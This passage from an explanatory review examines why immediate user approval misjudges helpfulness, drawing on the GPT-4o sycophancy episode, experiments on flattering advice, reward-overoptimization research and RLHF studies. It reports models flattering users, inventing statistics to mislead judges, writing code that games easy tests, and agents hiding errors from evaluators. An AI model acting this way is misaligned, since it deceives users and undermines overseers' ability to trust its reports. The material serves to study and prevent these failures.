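The share of clicks that are positive also depends on which users click. Suppose 10,000 people use a chatbot and 8,000 are satisfied. If 1% of the satisfied users press thumbs-up and 4% of the other 2,000 press thumbs-down, the developer gets 80 clicks of each kind, for an approval rate of 50%. Then suppose an update makes satisfied users feel more grateful, so that 3% of them click. The developer gets 240 thumbs-up and 80 thumbs-down, and approval rises to 75%, although the number of satisfied users hasn't changed.

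Follow-up messages can provide feedback from users who never use the rating buttons. "That's wrong" is a fairly clear complaint, and "it worked" is about the closest a chat log gets to a downstream outcome. But many approving messages come before the outcome is known. Sharma and colleagues found Claude's users replying "perfect" or "I'll send this" to drafts they hadn't yet sent. Some users later told Claude they regretted sending a draft, and others may have felt the same but never gone back to say so.

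Return visits are even more ambiguous. A tenant whose letter got her deposit back has no reason to return, while one whose letter failed may come back the next day for a stronger one. A student who had ChatGPT do her exercises will need it for the next set too. In both cases, counting visits would favor the less useful help. People probably abandon a tool that keeps failing them, so a developer can learn something from visits over many months, but not whether any particular reply helped.

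### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, on April 24 and 25, 2025, and began withdrawing it on April 28. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the first of two accounts OpenAI published that week. In that account, OpenAI attributed the model's behavior to focusing too much on short-term feedback and too little on how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

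The second account explains the training in more detail. OpenAI scores each reply with several weighted reward signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like it. The update combined several changes, including ones meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks.

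OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". This could happen even if no one altered the main signal. Suppose a candid reply scores 1.0 on the main signal and 0.2 on the thumbs signal, while a flattering reply scores 0.8 and 0.6. The candid reply scores higher on the main signal alone. If the developer adds the thumbs signal with a weight of 0.6, the candid reply gets 1.12 and the flattering one 1.16, so training would favor the flattering reply.

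OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. It said that user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift, and that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases. Neither account compares models trained with and without the thumbs signal, so outsiders can't tell how much of the change came from users' ratings.

Before release, OpenAI's offline evaluations, which test a model on prepared prompts, generally looked good, but none of the evaluations used to approve a release tracked sycophancy. Users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. Some of the company's expert testers said the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style, but they didn't specifically report sycophancy.

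Despite the testers' unease, OpenAI released the update because users had responded well to it in the A/B test. It later called this the wrong decision. The test may have measured users' reactions accurately, but OpenAI was mistaken to treat those reactions as sufficient evidence that the model was good for users.

User feedback also helped OpenAI find the problem. The company monitored this feedback, along with usage and internal signals, over the two days after release, and by Sunday had concluded that the model wasn't behaving as intended. It changed the model's system prompt that night and restored the previous version over the next day or so.

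OpenAI committed to blocking releases over problems with a model's behavior, even when A/B tests look good and the only evidence against release is qualitative. It began adding sycophancy tests to its release process, promised to give hands-on testing more weight, and planned to let some volunteers try certain models early. In its first account, OpenAI also promised to weigh users' long-term satisfaction heavily, but didn't explain how it would measure this. Users could also stay satisfied for a long time with advice that had harmed them.

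### Advice that takes the user's side

OpenAI's accounts describe one company's experience, with no control group that outsiders can examine. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two preregistered experiments with 1,604 participants on the effects of sycophantic advice.

In the first experiment, 804 people each imagined being in one of four disputes adapted from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. In all four, the forum's verdict was that the person had behaved badly, but GPT-4o had disagreed. Participants read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the forum.

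In the second experiment, 800 people recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with GPT-4o over eight rounds. The researchers instructed one version of the model to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the control version to treat them as unreasonable, unjustified and morally unacceptable.

The table shows the difference in average ratings between people who got the sycophantic version and people who got the other one. Willingness to repair the conflict combines three questions, about apologizing, making things better and changing one's own behavior.

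| Rating | Imagined dispute | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | −28% | −10% |
| Quality of the replies | +9% | +9% |
| Likelihood of using the model again for similar questions | +13% | +13% |

Participants also trusted the sycophantic version 6–9% more. A developer who chose a model only by its ratings and how likely users were to return would have picked the sycophantic version, even though it left people less willing to make peace.

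Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) added a third experiment when they published the work in *Science*, bringing the total to 2,405 participants. They gave 801 people the same kind of imagined dispute and told some that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had. People rated the reply higher when they thought a person had written it, but a reply that took their side affected their judgment about equally in both groups.

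The experiments compared approving replies with disapproving ones and included no neutral reply. Some of the difference in willingness to apologize may therefore come from the critical replies making people more contrite than they would have been with no advice. Cheng and colleagues explain that when they tried neutral replies, people often took them as approval.

The control condition also complicates the experiment on real conflicts. Nobody had judged who was at fault, and the critical model condemned users regardless of what they had done. Some participants must have behaved reasonably, and they had good reason to rate that model poorly. Being more willing to apologize might not have been an improvement for them.

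The imagined disputes avoid this problem because forum users had judged the person to be at fault. Participants still rated the sycophantic reply higher, but they were judging advice about someone else's behavior. No experiment used participants' own conflicts and also had an independent judgment that they were in the wrong, which is when flattery would do the most harm.

The researchers also measured what participants intended to do, but did not check whether they later apologized to anyone or went back to the model. The closest measure of behavior was the letters that participants wrote to the other person in the dispute. Among those who had read the critical reply, 75% apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read the sycophantic one. Writing such a letter takes more effort than ticking a box, but apologizing has few consequences when the dispute is imaginary.

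Replies that affirm the user are common. Cheng and colleagues gave 11 models 2,000 posts from the same forum, all with verdicts against the writer, and the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases on average. Their headline figure, that models affirm users' actions 49% more often than people do, appears to be an average of percentage-point gaps across three sets of prompts, because the human rate on the forum posts was zero by design and a relative increase from zero is undefined.

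### Approval for conversations that may mislead

Sharma and colleagues looked for related problems in real use. They call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgments aren't authentically her own, or her actions don't fit her values. It is seldom clear from a transcript what someone values, so they mainly measured the potential for each kind of harm.

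| Potential for | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | The assistant validates questionable beliefs | The assistant confirms delusions or makes up information |
| Distorted value judgments | The user regularly asks it to rule on right and wrong | The user systematically leaves moral judgment to it |
| Distorted actions | The user regularly hands over significant individual decisions | The user hands over many decisions in several areas of life |

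The team's 1.5 million conversations came from one week in December 2025. A small Claude model first removed irrelevant ones, such as purely technical requests, and a larger one rated the rest on a four-level scale from none to severe. Over 95% of its ratings fell within one level of a human's. That is a loose standard on a four-level scale, because a classifier could meet it while regularly confusing moderate cases with severe ones.

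Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, the potential for severely distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. The other two kinds were rarer but occurred in more than 1 in 10,000 conversations. Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 involving the first kind. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those on software development.

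#### Which conversations users liked

The researchers used a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. For all three kinds of potential distortion, conversations with a moderate or severe level had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the average rated conversation. The pattern was similar across subjects.

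Ratings differed more when there were signs of actual harm. Users who seemed to have adopted false beliefs still gave above-average ratings, while users who seemed to have acted or made judgments against their own values gave ratings well below average. These low ratings partly reflect the method, because the researchers often identified such cases by users' expressions of regret. But the contrast still shows a limit of in-product feedback, because users can press thumbs-down if they realize during a conversation that it has led them astray, but have no reason to if they have come to believe in a conspiracy.

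These figures don't show that the potential for distortion caused users to like the conversations. Each rating covered a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful assistant. Someone who spent two hours discussing a breakup may have valued the assistant's patience and ignored its judgment of her ex. People who have just confided in a chatbot may also be more inclined to leave a thumbs-up out of gratitude.

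Sharma and colleagues also warn about selection when they discuss trends. Conversations with moderate or severe potential became more common in the rated sample, especially after May 2025. This could reflect new models, users who had become more comfortable confiding in Claude, or a change in who leaves ratings. For example, as models improve, fewer people may leave ratings to complain about simple failures, so personal conversations would make up a larger share of the sample. The researchers don't attribute the increase to any one cause.

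#### A preference model's choices

The team also tested whether a preference model (also called a reward model) favored the kind of reply users appeared to prefer. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 3,600 conversations that invited a disempowering reply, and the researchers kept the 360 most likely to produce one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote 32 replies to each, and a grader marked which ones supported disempowerment. For example, if a user asked the model to settle a moral question, the grader would mark a direct verdict as disempowering, but not a reply that helped her consult her own values.

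The researchers used best-of-N sampling, which picks the highest-scoring of N replies. Suppose 40% of replies are disempowering and N = 4. A preference model that always scored disempowering replies below the others would pick one only when all four were disempowering, about 3% of the time ($0.4^4$). A model that always scored them above the others would pick one 87% of the time ($1 - 0.6^4$). A model whose scores were unrelated to disempowerment would pick one 40% of the time.

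Selecting more strongly for replies scored highly by a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless replies did not change the rate of disempowering replies much. The prompts were artificial, and the grader was noisy. It sometimes rated two replies with identical advice differently because one added a phrase such as "but you know best".

The preference model therefore didn't favor disempowering replies as strongly as the thumbs data might suggest, but it didn't really protect against them either. This fits OpenAI's view that raw user feedback can favor agreeable replies more than its main reward signal does. The comparison is loose because the companies used different models and Sharma's team didn't train anything on the thumbs data.

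### Liking, attachment and wellbeing over weeks

Randomly assigning users to chatbots with different styles lets researchers separate the effect of a style from the kind of person who seeks it out, which they can't do with logs. In longer trials, they can also track several outcomes that a thumbs-up combines into one rating.

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) assigned 2,028 British adults to talk with a version of Meta's Llama model for 5–10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people had a single conversation and returned a month later. The versions ranged from cold and formal to warm and relationship-seeking. The researchers created these versions by identifying a pattern in the model's internal activity that was associated with relationship-seeking replies, then adding or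 subtracting it in different amounts.

Participants rated the model after every conversation and answered questions about attachment each week, all on 100-point scales. The table compares the relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding versions of the model.

| What participants reported | Average difference | Over the month |
|---|---|---|
| The model was engaging | +7.4 points | Gap shrank from 11 points to 4 |
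| The model was helpful | +0.2 points (not significant) | No significant change in the gap |
| They felt understood and connected | +10.3 points | Fell for everyone, faster with warmer versions |
| They felt sad when conversations ended | +6.0 points | Rose for everyone, faster with warmer versions |

The gap in the first row shrank because people gradually tired of the warm versions and grew to like the cold ones. This matters for anyone who trains on early reactions, since first-day ratings would have overstated how much more engaging people would find the warm versions a month later. People also preferred moderately warm versions to the most extreme ones.

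Kirk and colleagues describe the result as a split between liking something and wanting it. Participants found the relationship-seeking versions less engaging as the weeks passed, yet felt sadder when conversations ended and became more interested in AI companionship. Much of the increase in sadness came in the last week, when they were about to lose daily access. Return visits could therefore stay high or even rise while people enjoyed them less.

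Four weeks of use brought no discernible benefit to participants' psychological and social health, so for these participants, neither enjoyment nor attachment was a sign of better wellbeing. This doesn't show that the chatbots harmed anyone.

Participants who discussed emotional and personal subjects rated the model 4.3 points less helpful, on average, than those who discussed UK policy, but scored 8.6 points higher on reliance. The reliance measure covered wanting to discuss problems with the AI between sessions, acting on its advice and using its information. By that measure, a chatbot can gain influence over people who don't find it especially helpful.

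A shorter trial at Google DeepMind also found that people's opinions of a model change over time. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) had 992 people seek relationship advice from a chatbot on five consecutive days. For one group, the chatbot remembered earlier sessions; for another, it had a summary of a survey they had filled in; and for a third, it had no personal information. Repeated use changed how competent and useful people found the AI, and how close they felt to it, more than personalization did. A developer who compares a new feature's regular users with newcomers could therefore mistake the effect of familiarity for an effect of the feature.

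The 992 participants had exactly five conversations each, 4,960 in total, so the results exclude anyone who dropped out. People who disliked the advice may have been more likely to leave. The trial in Britain also lost some participants, although 89% of the four-week group finished.

Akbulut and colleagues describe a study by Luettgau and others in which people reported following an AI's advice on health, careers and relationships after a 20-minute conversation. According to Sharma and colleagues, the study found no discernible long-term benefit to wellbeing. Following advice is stronger evidence of approval than a click, but if that finding is right, it doesn't establish that the advice helped the user.

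### Users who want comfort or want to defer

A user may know all this and still prefer the comforting reply. After a bad quarrel, she might want sympathy first and plan to think about her own part in it later. She might also have a chatbot write for her because she dislikes writing and doesn't mind how the words sound. In both cases, her thumbs-up accurately shows that she got what she wanted.

Sharma and colleagues suggest that the high ratings could reflect "a robust human desire to defer", and they don't regard deference as harmful in itself. Children defer to parents, and adults sometimes choose to put themselves under another person's authority. They see a danger when deference leads people to false beliefs or to judgments and actions that don't fit their values, especially when those people haven't given informed consent.

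The experiments suggest that people recognize some kinds of comfort better than others. In the four-week trial, participants rated a warm model as more engaging but not more helpful, so they could apparently distinguish warmth from usefulness. Cheng and colleagues' participants seem to have been less aware that they were getting sympathy rather than an impartial judgment, since they called the sycophantic model "objective" and "fair" about as often as the critical one.

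One way to test why people rate a sycophantic model higher would be to tell some of them beforehand that its stance was fixed. In the experiment on real conflicts, participants learned this only at the end. The researchers could instead have told a random half of them before they rated the conversation. If those participants still gave the sycophantic model higher marks, that would suggest they valued the support for its own sake. If the advantage disappeared, the participants who hadn't been told were probably treating the model's agreement as evidence that they were right.

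A developer could also ask users what they want before they see a reply. OpenAI lets people give ChatGPT standing instructions and, after the GPT-4o episode, announced plans for a choice of default personalities. If a user asks in advance for a sympathetic listener, her request is better evidence of what she wants on reflection than her reaction to a flattering message. The evidence would be even stronger if she kept the setting after a month and after learning how her conversations had turned out.

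Users' later judgments are also a limited test of consent. In Sharma's study, most users who appeared to act on distorted beliefs expressed continued belief rather than regret, so an absence of complaints doesn't show that people knowingly accepted the risk. To find out, a researcher would have to give them accurate information, then ask whether they would want the same kind of help again.

Even a fully informed user can judge only whether a response helped her. In the disputes that Cheng's participants described, someone else may have been owed an apology, but that person could not rate the response.

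## What happens when a model is trained on immediate approval

Training a model on an annotator's judgments makes high-scoring replies more likely, whether they scored highly because they help or because the annotator overrated them. Even if she overrates only one reply in a hundred, which makes her a good judge by most standards, the replies she overrates can become the ones the model usually gives.

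### How a small error grows

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, write the measured reward $U$ as the sum of the real benefit $V$ and an error $X$:

$$U = V + X$$

Suppose a model writes letters to landlords, and the judge scores 99% of them correctly. The benefits of the correctly scored letters are spread evenly between 0 and 10. The other 1% cite an impressive statute that doesn't exist. They have a benefit of 2, but the judge gives them 11. That is an error of 9 points for each of these letters, but only 0.09 points when averaged over all letters. The developer then generates several letters and keeps the one with the highest score.

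| Letters generated | Chance that the winner cites the false statute | Average score | Average error | Average benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5.06 | 0.09 | 4.97 |
| 10 | 10% | 9.27 | 0.86 | 8.41 |
| 100 | 63% | 10.60 | 5.71 | 4.89 |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 11.00 | 9.00 | 2.00 |

Choosing the highest-scoring of ten letters helps the tenant a great deal. Choosing from a hundred leaves her slightly worse off than a random letter would, and choosing from a thousand almost guarantees her a bad one. The score rises each time, so a developer who sees only scores would think each larger pool had helped. RLHF changes the model instead of selecting among finished letters, but it also shifts replies toward whatever scores well.

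Kwa and colleagues show that the outcome depends on how the errors are distributed. If very large errors are extremely rare, as under a bell curve, and the errors are unrelated to benefit, optimizing harder can keep increasing the benefit. If the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning extreme ones are fairly common, a model can receive an enormous reward while helping no more than it did before training.

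The usual penalty for drifting from the starting model gives little protection in the heavy-tailed case. Suppose the starting model gives a certain kind of reply once in 10,000 times, and the reward model overrates that reply by 1,000 points. A model that gives it 1% of the time gains about 10 points of average reward. With the weight of 0.02 that Ouyang and colleagues used for InstructGPT, the penalty for this change is less than 0.001 points.

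Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models and found that the scores mostly looked light-tailed. A deliberate search for text with extreme scores found nothing dramatic. These results are reassuring, but they doubt that real errors are unrelated to benefit. In the example of the letters, no error exceeds 9 points, but the selection still goes wrong because the errors fall on letters that help very little.

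### How far a developer can safely optimize

To find the point where further training starts to hurt, researchers need to know the true score of every reply. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) got around this by letting one fixed "gold" reward model play the part of the annotators. A second reward model learned from the gold model's choices, and the researchers optimized against the second one while tracking the gold score. In the reinforcement learning experiments, the gold score followed

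$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

where $d$ is the square root of the divergence, a measure of how far the trained model has moved from its starting point, and $a$ and $b$ depend on the reward model's size and data. If $a$ is 1 and $b$ is 0.5, the gold score peaks at 1.36 when $d$ is about 2.7 and is back to zero when $d$ is about 7.4. The drift penalty produced no measurable improvement in the gold score at a given distance.

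Dropping the separate reward model doesn't avoid the problem. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model directly on preference pairs, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits DPO and similar methods. Correcting for length didn't help and may have made the problem worse.

More data raises the ceiling slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove for a simplified model that the average gain over the starting model is at most

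$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the spread in quality among replies, $K$ is the divergence, $M$ is the number of comparisons, and $p$ is the share of all possible replies that are relevant to a given prompt. If $p$ is 1, going from 10,000 comparisons to a million raises the limit set by the data by only about a fifth. The practical advice is to let $K$ grow with the logarithm of the amount of data and no faster. The predicted pattern closely fitted experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons.

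These experiments treat the gold model's opinion as the truth, so they leave out half of the problem. The error has two parts:

$$U = V + X_{\text{judge}} + X_{\text{model}}$$

$X_{\text{model}}$ is the reward model's error in predicting the judge's preferences, and $X_{\text{judge}}$ is the judge's own error about what helps. Collecting more comparisons from the same judge reduces $X_{\text{model}}$ but not $X_{\text{judge}}$.

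### Judges with three minutes

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) used two tasks with known answers to study the judge's own error. In one task, a model read a long passage, picked one of two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program. The models had 7 billion parameters each, which is small by today's standards.

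The researchers trained the reading model against two reward models, one built for the task and one built from Arena votes. For programming, they had too few human judgments to train a reward model. They had noticed that people check programs with a couple of simple tests, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests.

Thirty-five experienced readers and ten students then judged the results. The readers had three minutes per question with the passage in front of them, and the students had ten minutes per program and could run it. They earned more money for correct judgments. "Wrong answers approved" covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

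| Task and reward | Change in approval | Judges' error rate | Wrong answers approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, reward model from Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed. In the first row, the judges did worse than chance. They made at least as much effort, spending slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original's (558 seconds against 540) and writing slightly more tests. The trained reading model backed wrong answers with invented statistics and more consistent arguments. One of the trained model's programs passed every test its judge wrote but only 27% of the full set, compared with 58% for the original model's program. When Wen and colleagues trained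 on true correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often.

#### A failed replication

The reading results now look much weaker as evidence about ordinary RLHF. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll inspected the code and found that the passages, which averaged about 5,000 tokens (word pieces), were cut to fewer than 500 for training. By GPT-4o's assessment, 86–88% of the shortened passages no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models were not given the passage at all. A model trained this way can't learn to answer correctly, because a reward model that can't tell which answer is right can only reward arguments that sound good.

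Chandna and colleagues repeated the Arena-votes version with a newer model and gave the full passage to both that model and the reward model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas the original experiment had found no gain. To separate the effect of the full passages from that of the newer model, they also ran the newer model with the old truncation. Accuracy then stayed close to chance, but it no longer fell as the reward rose.

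In a reply published with *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, a second version of the critique, the original team says that truncation is common in popular training software. They also say they withheld the passage on purpose, to imitate people who have no time to check a long document. That defense is reasonable for a study of badly informed judges, but the original paper presented its setup as standard practice and mentioned neither the truncation nor the decision to withhold the passage.

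The critics didn't repeat the human study, so the finding that people approved more wrong answers hasn't been overturned. But it applies to a model trained in a setup where honesty couldn't earn more reward. The programming result has held up better. About a third of the programming problems were cut short, but the critics say they would be somewhat surprised if such flaws explained most of the effect. However, the model was rewarded for passing two easy tests, which only imitate a hurried human judge.

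### Judges who see only part of the work

More time wouldn't help evaluators who can't see what happened. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyzes an example in which an agent installs software and can hide error messages from an evaluator who reads only the log.

Say a successful installation is worth 10 to the user and a failure with a visible error is worth −4. A hidden failure is worth −6, because the user doesn't know there is anything to fix. An empty log might also mean that the agent never tried, which is worth 0. An evaluator who thinks there is a 20% chance of a hidden failure values the empty log at 0.2 × (−6) = −1.2. She therefore prefers it to a visible error, and training on her choices favors hiding errors. She would have to consider a hidden failure more than two-thirds likely before the incentive disappeared. (The values are invented, but the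 paper's example has a threshold of the same kind.)

Too much suspicion does damage as well. An evaluator who assumes that silence means no work was done will reward an agent for filling the log with details the user doesn't want. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification, and they call the first problem deceptive inflation. They define the evaluator's overestimate of a sequence of events $s$ as

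$$E^+(s) = \max\big(0,\ G_{\text{obs}}(s) - G(s)\big)$$

where $G$ is the true value and $G_{\text{obs}}$ is the value the evaluator expects from what she can see. Deceptive inflation means scoring better in her eyes than the best possible behavior would, while increasing her average overestimate. Their main theorem assumes that the same events always look the same to her. If the behavior that looks best to her isn't truly the best, it must involve deceptive inflation, overjustification or both.

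A developer who knew exactly what the evaluator believed could correct for some of this. In four small simulated tests, standard training failed every time, while training that accounted for the evaluator's beliefs found the best behavior in three. In the fourth, the evaluator's choices were consistent with more than one set of values, so no amount of data could show which set she held.

The theorem is about incentives and can't show how often real systems hide failures. Lang and colleagues cite Wen's experiment as evidence that the danger arises in practice, but the failed replication weakens that evidence.

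### Judging advice after the outcome

Someone who sees everything a chatbot did still can't see what will happen next. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, argue that this is enough to corrupt training. They compare two ways of valuing a conversation:

$$V_{\text{foresight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b}[U(s)], \qquad V_{\text{hindsight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P}[U(s)]$$

$U$ is how well things turn out for the user, given the facts $s$. In foresight, the evaluator averages $U$ over her own beliefs $b$, which the conversation has shaped. In hindsight, the facts come from a separate world model $P$, a program that predicts outcomes without reading the conversation.

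A shopper needs a television that plays 3D films, but none of those on offer does. Buying one that did would be worth 1 to her, and buying one that doesn't is worth −1. If the chatbot claims that one of them does and she is 90% sure it is right, she expects 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8 from buying it. If the chatbot admits that none does, she buys nothing and gets 0. With feedback before the purchase, the false claim scores 0.8 points higher than the truth. With feedback afterwards, it scores 1 point lower, because the purchase turned out to be worth −1. The chatbot can then still raise its score by influencing her to buy something that suits her, but not by raising her hopes alone.

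The experiments score each purchase the same way. An unsuitable product counts as −1 and buying nothing as 0. A suitable product scores

$$U = \frac{\text{lowest price of a suitable product}}{\text{price paid}}$$

so a customer who pays $1,000 when $800 would have done gets 0.8. The measure is crude, because it treats walking away from a perfect product the same as walking away from three bad ones. It does give a useful baseline, though, since anyone can score 0 by ignoring the chatbot and keeping their money.

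#### Satisfied customers with the wrong television

Liang and colleagues trained two small Llama models to advise on shopping, restaurants and online courses. The chatbot knew the details of three options, and the customer had to ask for them. A larger Llama model played the customer, judged the conversations and served as the world model. For each setting, the team collected 11,000 comparisons, made either right after the customer's decision or once she had learned whether the purchase met her needs.

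During training on immediate feedback, satisfaction rose while the customers' results got worse. The table shows shopping results for Llama 2, with both measures on a scale from −1 to 1. PPO is the reinforcement learning algorithm used in standard RLHF.

| Training method | Feedback | Satisfaction | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Immediate | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | Hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| PPO | Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
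| PPO | Hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |

An average of −0.71 means that at least 71% of the simulated customers bought something unsuitable. They would have done better to buy nothing, yet they rated the service about 4.9 out of 5. PPO did more harm than DPO. This is expected if the error grows with optimization, because PPO keeps generating new replies and reinforcing those that score well. The restaurant and course advisers showed the same pattern.

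Satisfaction dropped clearly after hindsight training, to about 3.8 out of 5, though the paper describes it as still high. A developer choosing by ratings would have picked the chatbot that misled people.

Two hundred people then tried shopping chatbots built on Llama 3, half with the model trained on immediate feedback and half with the one trained on hindsight. They rated the service after deciding whether to buy, and again after buyers learned whether the product met their needs.

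| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (out of 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People's first ratings of the two chatbots were nearly the same, even though one chatbot left people worse off than if they had bought nothing. For the chatbot trained on immediate feedback, a person's first rating did not correlate significantly with the benefit they got.

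The study used only ten shopping scenarios, and its significance tests don't seem to allow for the chance that those ten were unusual. Participants followed requirements the researchers gave them, chose from a few set questions and spent no money of their own. They also couldn't look up the product elsewhere, as a real shopper could, so false claims were more likely to mislead them.

#### Whether the simulated people and outcomes are good enough

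A language model playing the customer supplied the training feedback, so the method depends on how well it imitates real customers. Liang and colleagues checked this by having 30 people judge each of ten scenarios. The model preferred the same store as the majority in all ten, and its actions matched people's 95% of the time. But matching all ten would still be fairly likely if the true match rate were 90%, and majority votes hide differences between individuals, which the simulated users in *PRISM-X* captured poorly.

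The errors may also lean toward agreeableness. *Interactive Dialogue Agents via Reinforcement Learning on Hindsight Regenerations* (Hong, Lin and colleagues, 2024) used language models to continue conversations with people and found that many of the models, without further training, produced overly agreeable replies. A simulated customer who believes everything would make immediate feedback look more harmful than it is. But real people also bought the wrong products in the human study, which suggests that gullible simulations aren't the whole explanation. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) tests simulations more strictly by comparing simulated with real users across 4,000 conversations to see whether they criticize the assistant at the same points.

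For shopping, PPO still produced a benefit when the small chatbot's own underlying model replaced the larger world model in simulating outcomes, though the benefit fell from 0.18 to 0.12. Liang and colleagues explain that errors in the simulated outcomes don't depend on what the chatbot says, so it can't gain by encouraging them.

That argument covers only part of the risk. A world model can be wrong about which choices turn out well, and training will then favor the wrong choices. If simulated landlords always pay after a formal letter, the model being trained will learn to write formal letters, even if it describes them honestly. A product table can show whether a television plays 3D films, but no such table exists for how landlords react.

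The simulation also has to run long enough. Liang and colleagues prove that what happens after the last simulated step $N$ can change the comparison between two conversations by at most

$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}(\bar{r} - \underline{r})}{1 - \gamma}$$

where $\gamma$ is the weight of each step relative to the one before and $\bar{r} - \underline{r}$ is the largest possible difference in reward at any step. If that difference is 1 and $\gamma$ is 0.9, the unseen future could shift the result by 9 points with no steps of hindsight, 3.1 after ten steps and 0.4 after thirty. Advice about a career would need a much longer simulation than advice about a dishwasher.

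Feedback given in hindsight can also miss what a chatbot left out. In one failure the paper reports, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, at $950 and $770. The hindsight-trained chatbot mentioned only the $950 one, and the customer bought it, for a score of 0.81. She learned that her dishwasher was suitable but never found out about the cheaper one. In some experiments, Liang and colleagues revealed the facts about every option, which would expose such an omission, but few people get that information about the options they passed up.

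### When the gap stays small

A developer who stops early can gain a lot from an imperfect judge, as the choice among ten letters shows. But it is hard to know when to stop, because the score keeps rising after the benefit has started to fall. That turning point may also differ between reward models, as the contrast between Anthropic's preference model and OpenAI's thumbs-up signal suggests.

Checkable tasks leave less room for error if the checks are thorough. Wen's programs could be checked, but rewarding a model for passing the two easiest tests produced code that failed many of the others. Rewarding full correctness produced better programs that misled people less.

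Informed judges help for a similar reason. A model gains less from a persuasive wrong answer when it can find the right one and the judge can recognize it. Training had taught nothing useful, but it raised accuracy by 23 points once both the reward model and the language model were given the whole passage.

Advice such as the tenant's letter meets few of these conditions. A developer can limit the optimization and have someone check that the statute exists. But no judge can tell from the letter that the landlord has lost her bank details, and a simulated landlord would reveal this only if someone had thought to include it.

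## How to measure helpfulness by its results, and what stands in the way

An annotator can't tell from reading a letter whether it will get a tenant's deposit back, but a developer could ask the tenant a month later. Balepur and colleagues want developers to do more of this, arguing that making models helpful takes feedback from people who have used a model's help, as well as preferences about what looks helpful.

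### The argument and its weak points

The argument for measuring results has four steps:

1. Whether an answer is helpful depends on its effects on the user.
2. People's immediate preferences predict those effects imperfectly.
3. Researchers can measure the effects well enough to compare models.
4. The effects should therefore guide how developers evaluate models and, where possible, how they train them.

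The first step is easy to accept when the user is a tenant who wants her money back. It fits less well when the user only wants to enjoy reading the answer, as with a joke or a bedtime story. That enjoyment could count as an effect on the user, but a quick vote measures it directly. The step therefore supports waiting for results only when the user wants something beyond the answer.

Luck also complicates the first step. Even the best letter fails if the landlord goes bankrupt, and a careless one appears to work if he was about to pay anyway. A developer can learn little from one outcome, but luck evens out over many tenants if each receives a randomly chosen letter.

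Preferences predict results imperfectly, but they may be good enough, because developers mostly need to compare models rather than individual replies. If annotators lean even slightly toward more helpful replies, thousands of comparisons will rank the models correctly, as long as the annotators' mistakes don't favor one of the models. That condition often fails, because one model may write in a style that annotators overrate or may have been trained on earlier preferences that contain the same mistakes.

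Whether researchers can measure results well enough depends on the task. Even METR, which had already run one careful trial of AI coding tools, got only weak evidence from its second trial.

The last step needs a further assumption, because a measure that works for comparing two finished models can fail as a training reward, just as ratings can. A developer could, without contradiction, evaluate models by their results and still train them on preferences.

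### Ways to observe results

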